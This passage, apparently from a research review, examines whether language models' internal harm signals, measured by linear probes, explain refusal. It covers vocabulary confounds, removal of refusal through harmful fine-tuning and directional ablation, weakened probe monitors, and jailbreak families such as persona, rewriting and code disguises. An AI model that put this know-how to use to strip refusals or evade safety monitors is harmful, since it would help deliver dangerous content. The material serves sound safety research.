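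Other classifiers trained on the same 200 prompts failed in the opposite way. Logistic probes, SVMs with a curved boundary and small neural networks flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The logistic probes ranked the prompts somewhat better than difference of means did, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89.

Scores fell further for word-count and character-count classifiers than for the probes. With the same training data, these classifiers reached 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad comparison but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, so almost nothing they had learned about AdvBench's vocabulary helped on the pairs. The probes scored at least 0.13 higher there than the better of the two classifiers, so they had learned more than a list of words.

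Training new probes on the matched pairs restored the separation, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs for three of the models. But a word-count classifier trained in the same way reached 0.955, so these scores are not good evidence that the models represent harm separately from topic. In a direct comparison, Schwarz found no measurable advantage for activations over text features in any of the three models. The pairs share a topic but not every word, and the harmless requests probably contain recurring terms for legitimate work, such as "analysis" or "moderation", which a classifier can learn from the training pairs.

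Probes that were not trained on the pairs give better evidence that the models represent the distinction. Schwarz assembled 4,082 other requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and fitted probes to them, using a version of difference of means that corrects for scatter within each class. Averaged over the tokens of the user's text, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs and ranked the harmful request higher in every pair. At thresholds set on the other requests, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main collection and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three collections, they caught 56% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%.

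The first probes evidently learned a poor boundary from AdvBench and Alpaca, and better training data and methods produced a much more useful one. Schwarz trained the text-only classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca or on the matched pairs, but not on the 4,082 requests, so vocabulary could still explain part of the improvement.

### What an untrained network can separate

A network with random weights is another baseline. It gives each token an arbitrary vector and mixes these vectors arbitrarily, so its hidden states contain no learned information about harm. But prompts with different words still produce different hidden states, which a linear classifier can use to tell the prompts apart. If a probe works well on such a network, the prompts must be separable by wording alone.

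An exploratory study posted on a research forum followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through 39 stages of training, from random weights to the finished chat model. At each stage, the researchers computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harmful prompt from the BeaverTails collection, with Alpaca as the harmless set. They always used layer 15, which had given the best result in the finished model. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the directions already separated harmful from harmless with very high AUROC near the start of training.

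The researchers then had a language model rewrite both the harmful and harmless test prompts, changing the vocabulary but keeping the meaning. At early stages, AUROC for some categories dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to 1 even with random weights, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained cues unrelated to meaning. After instruction training, AUROCs on the rewritten prompts were high, which suggests that the finished model no longer depended on the specific words in the training prompts. However, the early results make it hard to tell how much of the score reflects meaning.

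The researchers also used the cleaned prompts from Wang and colleagues' study, which replace dangerous terms with harmless ones but keep the sentence structure. When probes had to separate harmful prompts from their cleaned versions, AUROC was close to chance for the random network and rose fairly steadily during training. The rise must come from something the model learned, which could be an understanding of the request or only the knowledge that the dangerous terms belong together. With paraphrased versions of the cleaned prompts, scores were again high early in training, because the harmful and harmless prompts again differed in structure.

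Directions computed from randomly assigned labels had an average AUROC of 0.51 over 20 attempts, so the method does not produce high scores by itself, although in the later stages single attempts could score well or badly by chance. For true and false statements about cities, AUROC rose during training rather than starting near its maximum. The high initial scores for harm therefore probably come from the very different language of the harmful and harmless prompts in the collections used. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly warns that its harmful prompts and its sensitive but harmless ones came from different datasets, so their separability in early layers may reflect wording.

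### When the signal reverses

Harder harmless prompts also affect detectors that do not draw a linear boundary. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured a model's uncertainty about the next token as it read through a prompt. They converted each hidden state h into probabilities p(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, using the model's own output matrix, and computed the entropy

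H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is high when many next tokens seem possible. The researchers scored each prompt by how consistently entropy moved in one direction from token to token, with the direction fixed for each model. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, one such score had an average AUROC of 0.941 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.759 for Gemma 7B. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two other collections, and the harmless ones came from general chat data and WildJailbreak.

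When Nikolenko and colleagues then switched to the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which deal with sensitive subjects such as the disposal of hazardous medical waste, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. They attribute the drop to overlap between the two classes and conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful.

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5. Llama's AUROC against StrongREJECT, one of the harmful collections, was 0.09, meaning the harmless prompt scored higher in 91% of comparisons. The two sets still differed strongly, but in the wrong direction. Length or sentence form could cause this reversal if it varied between collections independently of harm. Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with length, vocabulary and hidden-state probes as future work. The entropy score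 had already reached 0.931 for Llama at layer 4 of 32, which suggests the feature behind it needs little processing. The study did not train a linear classifier on the hidden states, so it doesn't show that harmful and sensitive harmless prompts are inseparable there.

### How much separation remains

AUROC makes losses near its upper limit look small. The normal model introduced earlier gives a more even scale by converting AUROC into the distance between the two classes, D = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), measured in standard deviations. The table shows this distance for the results of Tsatsos and Schwarz.

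| Comparison | Probes, D | Best text-only classifier, D |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench against XSTest's safe prompts | 3.8–4.4 | 3.1 |
| XSTest, unseen types | 1.6–2.1 | 0.9 |
| OR-Bench, toxic against alarming harmless | 0.6–1.4 | 0.5 |
| Same-topic pairs, frozen difference of means | 0.7–1.5 | 0.2 |
| Same-topic pairs, retrained | 2.9–3.6 | 2.4 |

Matching the topic removed 65% to 82% of the separation that Schwarz's frozen probes had on the broad comparison. Tsatsos's probes lost at least 37% of their separation when alarming harmless prompts from OR-Bench replaced the Alpaca instructions. The distances (D) for the broad comparison are approximate, because at an AUROC of 0.998 a few prompts can change D considerably.

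Word counts alone reached about 40% to 50% of the probes' separation on unseen XSTest types, and 36% to 82% on OR-Bench. On the same-topic pairs, they reached at most about a third of the frozen probes' separation. The probes' lead over word counts is evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that a probe only detects keywords. For Llama on OR-Bench, however, that lead is only about 0.1 standard deviations.

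Some of the probes' lead over the text-only classifier may still come from knowledge of individual words. A text-only classifier trained on 450 prompts can't recognize an unfamiliar noun as a weapon or a possible victim, whereas the language model learned such meanings from a vast amount of text. More training data would strengthen the text-only classifier. In Lee and Kondor's toxicity test, the text-only AUROC rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,082. Comparing the probes with text-only classifiers that have similar knowledge of vocabulary would better measure what the probes gain from the meaning of the whole request.

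These figures are for prompts in ordinary spelling. Schwarz also altered the spacing of 151 matched pairs for Qwen2.5 32B, but the altered prompts no longer fit within the 64 tokens the probe used, so any change in their scores could come from the missing text as well as from the altered spacing.

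## Whether surviving separability keeps a model refusing

A model may stop refusing harmful prompts even if they remain separable from harmless ones after a disturbance. Separability might be sufficient for refusal, so that any model that separates the prompts refuses the harmful ones. It might be necessary, so that no model can refuse selectively without it. Or the two might only tend to occur together.

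Much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments that change the model's weights rather than the prompts. Researchers train or edit a model to remove or add refusal, then check whether its hidden states still separate the same harmful and harmless prompts. Because the wording stays fixed, a change in vocabulary cannot explain a change in the result. But altering the weights can break parts of a model that a typo or disguised wording would leave intact, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about disturbed prompts.

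### Separable prompts without refusals

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters a small amount of further training on harmful examples. The original models refused 91% to 100% of AdvBench requests. After the heaviest training, they refused at most 6%.

To test whether the separation survived, the researchers fitted a logistic probe to each original model's last-token hidden states at four depths, then applied it unchanged to the retrained model. They used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single safety dataset, which a word-count classifier separated with an AUROC of only 0.834 to 0.846. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts were too easy to separate by wording alone, as a word-count classifier reached 0.992 on them.

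For Llama 3.1 8B, the frozen probe's AUROC after the harmful training was between 0.892 and 0.997, depending on the layer and the training run. Across all six models, its AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995, and the probe beat word counts in 67 of 72 cases.

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the probe was trained on the same prompts it was tested on. It may have learned peculiarities of individual prompts that persist through further training of the model, which would explain how 0.997 could exceed the 0.958 to 0.973 that probes reached on held-out prompts in the original Llama. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama test with separate training and test prompts, the AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, so the lowest result was barely above the 0.813 achieved with word counts.

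Another of their experiments is a cleaner test of whether separability is enough to keep a model refusing, although they ran it to evaluate a defence. They repeated the harmful training with the lower layers locked. The locked layers compute exactly the same hidden states for a prompt as in the original model, so any separation in those layers, linear or not, survives. The table gives ranges over three training runs, and its last column shows how many replies Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe.

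| Model | Layers locked | Refusals, original | Refusals, no layers locked | Refusals, lower layers locked | Unsafe replies, lower layers locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 89–92% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 23–63% |
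| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 65–84% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 70–86% |

Llama's locked layers include layers 9 and 14, where probes on the original model had AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.972. The model kept that separation and still refused almost nothing, so separability in the lower half of a network is not enough to make a model refuse.

The last column suggests that the surviving signal sometimes influenced the reply in other ways. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a standard phrase, such as "I cannot". With the lower layers locked, the share of replies without such a phrase that Llama Guard still judged safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these replies contained a legal or ethical warning. In one, the model repeated a request for a data-stealing program and added that this was illegal and unethical. Such replies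 were much less common in Llama, at 9%.

### A threshold shift and what it leaves unexplained

After the harmful training, the frozen probe usually still ranked the prompts in roughly the right order, but its old cut-off often no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. On equal numbers of each, where guessing would give 50%, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% and was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 cases.

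A threshold shift accounts for much of this. Accuracy tended to be lower the further the average score had moved, measured in standard deviations of the original scores (rank correlation −0.80). The scores seem to have moved mostly towards the harmless side. In some layers of Tulu and OLMo 2 7B, accuracy was 33% or 34% on a test set in which a third of the prompts were harmless, which is about what a probe would score by labelling every prompt harmless.

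Lee and colleagues tried to repair the probe's threshold using only harmless prompts, which a developer can easily collect. They kept the probe's weights and reset the threshold so that 5% of the harmless calibration prompts exceeded it. Accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97% on four of the models. In OLMo 2 7B, it was at least 96% at layer 9 but at most 70% at layer 24. In some cases the new threshold was worse than the old one.

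On Llama, with separate prompts for training, calibration and testing, recalibrating the monitor's threshold raised balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on harmless ones) from 60.2% to 71.3%. The new threshold flagged between 4% and 9% of harmless test prompts, which implies that it caught only about half of the harmful ones. Recalibration therefore restored some of the monitor's accuracy, but the researchers did not claim that it restored any of the model's refusals.

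A threshold shift might also partly explain the missing refusals. If the model's refusal mechanism works like a probe with a fixed cut-off, lowering the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together would make it answer both. This can't be the whole explanation, because refusals also vanished when the lower layers were locked and the scores there could not change.

To test what the damaged models could still do, the researchers copied hidden states into them from the original model. They replaced the state of every token at one layer, both in the prompt and in the reply as the model wrote it. In Llama, doing this at layer 15 brought the refusal rate back to between 77% and 91%. The layers above had also changed during the harmful training, but they could still produce a refusal from an undamaged state. States copied from an unrelated harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the copied state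 had to carry something specific to harmful requests.

Replacing the states at layer 12 restored refusals to at most 5%. The copied states were intact, and probes separate harmful from harmless prompts well at that depth, but the damaged later layers apparently failed to pass on what refusal depends on. Recovery at layer 15 does not show that the harm signal alone was enough, because the original model may already have started to form its refusal by that layer, and the copied state would include that too.

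### Models before refusal training

Lee and colleagues also fitted new probes to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B, using the same prompts and chat template as for the chat versions. The AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining, which explains why it can remain after refusal is removed.

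Chat training improved the separation. At each layer tested, it roughly halved the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order, but this does not show that the improvement produces refusals.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They examined the attention term and the MLP term that each layer adds to the hidden state. A linear probe measured how well each term separated harmful from harmless prompts. To measure refusal, the researchers used the model's output matrix to turn a hidden state h into a score z for each possible next token, and computed

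R(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where the first sum runs over tokens typical of refusals and the second over tokens typical of compliance. They then measured how much each term raised R for harmful prompts compared with harmless ones.

Chat training did not consistently improve the probes' AUROC, but in all 18 pairs of base and chat models it increased the MLP terms' total contribution to refusal on harmful prompts. The median share of positive contributions from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. The researchers gave the base and chat models different inputs and read them at different positions, which complicates the comparison, but the increase also appeared in all six pairs they retested with identical inputs and positions.

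In these models, refusal training mainly added a response to a distinction that already existed. Weng and colleagues also looked for a causal link between that distinction and refusal. Replacing attention terms in earlier layers changed R at the end of the network, and restoring the later MLP terms to their original values removed much of that change. Information passing through attention therefore affects refusal partly through the later MLPs. But attention carries much information besides whether a prompt is harmful, so the experiment does not isolate the harm signal.

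Base models are an imperfect example of separability without refusal, because some of them refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports substantial refusal rates in Qwen's pretrained models and suggests that their pretraining data contained examples of aligned behaviour. Some of the pairs that Weng and colleagues studied are Qwen models, but none of the three base models that Lee and colleagues tested are.

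### Models with refusal removed

Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals with directional ablation, which can be made permanent by editing the weights. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared models edited this way with their base and chat versions. The main comparison used four small models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters each.

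For each version, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, representing each prompt by the largest value of each coordinate across its tokens. These prompts had no final punctuation or chat template. The test prompts also included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the safe prompts from XSTest, none of which were used for fitting. The table shows results for a direction optimised to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

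| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat | AUROC, refusal removed | TPR at 1% FPR, chat | TPR at 1% FPR, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 76.6% | 74.2% |

Llorente-Saguer states that the edited models' AUROC stayed within 0.003 of the chat models', but the detailed results show larger gaps of 0.007 for Qwen2.5 and 0.005 for Qwen3.5. The gap for Qwen2.5 is 0.014 when the direction is a plain difference of means. Measured by AUROC, the separation still survived almost completely. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.6 percentage points in Qwen2.5, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the drop.

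Vocabulary could explain much of the high AUROC. Llorente-Saguer trained the probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, which Lee and colleagues separated almost perfectly using word counts alone. Llorente-Saguer compared the directions with random ones and with a measure of how predictable the text was, but not with a word-count classifier. A model would still represent which words a prompt contains after its refusal was removed, so the result does not establish that the edited models recognised harm rather than vocabulary. Llorente-Saguer also reports no refusal rates for the edited models, which came from an online community.

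Whether the separation survives also depends on which tokens are read. In the chat models, the direction that separated prompts across all their tokens was about 73° from the refusal direction at the last prompt token. When Llorente-Saguer removed the refusal direction from the hidden states and fitted new probes, the AUROC changed by at most 0.020 across all tokens but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last prompt token. The large drop there is unsurprising, since the removed direction was the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at that position. Still, the good results for the edited models came from reading all the tokens, so they are weak evidence about the last prompt token, where the model begins generating its reply.

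In Gemma 3, chat training rotated the harm direction by 73°. A probe fitted to the base model and applied unchanged to the chat model caught 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, while one fitted to the chat model at the same layer caught 75.1%. The losses were much smaller in the other three model families.

### Strengthening the harm signal

If separability were enough to keep a model refusing because the harm signal itself triggers refusal, strengthening that signal should reliably make the model refuse. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test showed that harmfulness and refusal can have different effects on an answer. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for eleven kinds of harm in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

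They first computed a harm direction v_c for each kind of harm c, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and sentence forms. They then subtracted the part that lay along a general harm direction of length one, v̂_g:

v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

The remaining component is specific to one kind of harm and perpendicular to the general direction. The researchers added it to the hidden states of harmless prompts. In one test, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. In the other, they gave it only the request and recorded whether it refused.

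A component that strongly affects whether a model judges requests harmful does not necessarily have a strong effect on refusal. In Qwen2.5, the component for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of harmless requests. The component for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points, yet the model refused 7.1%.

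The two effects still tended to rise together across the eleven kinds of harm, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.94 in each model. The experiment also removed the general harm direction, which might be the part that matters most for refusal. The two percentages are not exactly comparable, because the researchers changed only the request's tokens in the first test but also changed the template tokens after it in the second.

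The added components were perpendicular to the general harm direction at the layer where the researchers added them, but they usually made later hidden states more similar to it. Later layers can evidently convert one kind of harm signal into another, so a probe that reads one direction at one layer may miss information that later affects refusal.

### Training harm and refusal signals together

Chua and colleagues tried to make refusal follow recognition more reliably. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), uses four directions. Two are the usual prompt-side harmfulness and refusal directions, which they computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. On the response side, they averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the reply and computed

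harmfulness = mean(harmful replies) − mean(benign replies)

refusal = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful replies)

The researchers obtained the harmful replies by suppressing the model's refusal direction. The refusals and the harmful replies answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel out of the second direction.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the persona, rewritten and code prompts described earlier each suppressed one or both prompt-side signals. The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. Persona prompts and rewritten requests kept moderate to high scores on both directions, and only code requests looked like harmless ones.

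Llama answered the rewritten requests despite their high score on the refusal direction, which is hard for any simple account of refusal to explain. During the reply, persona prompts and rewritten requests also scored high on the response-side refusal direction, yet the model kept complying. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal came too late. But the response-side refusal direction points away from harmful replies by definition, so a high score for a harmful reply is surprising. Chua and colleagues took each family's score at the token where its signal peaked, which may have exaggerated the score.

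HARC fine-tunes the model so that both signals are strong for harmful prompts and weak for harmless ones. Let p_h be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_r the corresponding value for refusal at the last prompt token. The penalty for a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r)

where m is a target value. It disappears once both similarities reach m. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is max(0, p_h) + max(0, p_r). The same penalties apply to the response-side directions. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its replies to harmless ones close to those of the original model.

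The next table compares HARC with ordinary training on the same prompts and refusals. Attack success is the share of disguised requests that the model answered harmfully, averaged over four families: rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code. CoCoNot, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

| Model and training | Attack success, average | Attack success, code | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
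|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

HARC made both models much more resistant to disguised requests without the rise in wrongful refusals that ordinary training caused. In Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for every family except code, where the rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

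These gains do not show that the harm signal now triggers refusal. The penalty adds a term for harmfulness to a term for refusal, so training can reduce the penalty by strengthening refusal without connecting it to the harm signal. Ordinary training also lacked the term that protects harmless replies, which may account for much of the difference in wrongful refusals. Persona prompts would have been the most direct test, because they keep the harm signal but lose the refusal signal. HARC moved the hidden states for these prompts towards those of plain harmful requests, but the researchers measured attack success only for the other families.

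Code requests improved least, and their hidden states continued to resemble those of harmless prompts. This fits the idea that HARC depends on an existing harm signal. Chua and colleagues argue that these requests improved little because training receives almost no gradient when a hidden state is nearly perpendicular to the directions. But the gradient of the cosine in their penalty with respect to the hidden state h has length sin θ / ‖h‖, where θ is the angle between h and the direction. This length is largest at 90°. A simpler explanation is that the training prompts were not disguised as code, and what the model learned from them generalized only to prompts it already represented similarly.

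### What refusal requires

Separability is clearly not enough to make a model refuse, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with locked lower layers showed. Whether refusal requires separability is harder to judge, because the requirement is almost guaranteed in one sense but doubtful in another.

Suppose a model refuses a share a of harmful prompts and a share b of harmless ones. Treated as a yes-or-no classifier, its refusals have an AUROC of

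(1 + a − b) / 2

if a tie counts as half. In one set of tests by Lee and colleagues, the original models refused an average of 95.5% of AdvBench and 3.5% of XSTest's safe prompts, which gives 0.96. The model chooses the first token of its reply from the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token. If that token reveals whether a refusal will follow, the hidden state must separate the two kinds of prompt at least this well.

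The separation there should even be roughly linear. Let h′ be the hidden state after the model's final normalisation, and let u_r and u_c be the rows of the output matrix for a typical first token of a refusal and of a compliant answer. The model prefers the refusal when

(u_r − u_c) · h′ > 0

and this is a flat boundary. With many possible first tokens the boundary is less simple, but a model that refuses selectively will generally show near-linear separability at this position. A probe that succeeds there may have found only the decision to refuse.

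The experiments support only the claim that selective refusal needs some difference between harmful and harmless prompts by the time the reply begins. A model that refuses everything needs no such difference. Even selective refusal does not require a particular harmfulness direction in an earlier layer or at the words of the request. Some refusals occur without that signal, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmless prompts which a model wrongly refused mostly looked harmless at the last instruction token.

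The claim that harm signals contribute to refusal is better supported, because adding them can make a model refuse. How closely harm signals and refusal change together depends on the disturbance and the measurement. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning five models on harmful examples cut the probability that a reply would open with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and turned the models' harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4°. With a defence that preserved much of the refusal, the directions turned by only 20.4°. This association is consistent with a causal link, but the same training changed both, and a rotation does not necessarily make harmful and harmless prompts less separable. The association was even weaker under the typing errors that David and colleagues tested, because the edits that hurt their single-token probe most seem to have changed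 the fewest refusals.
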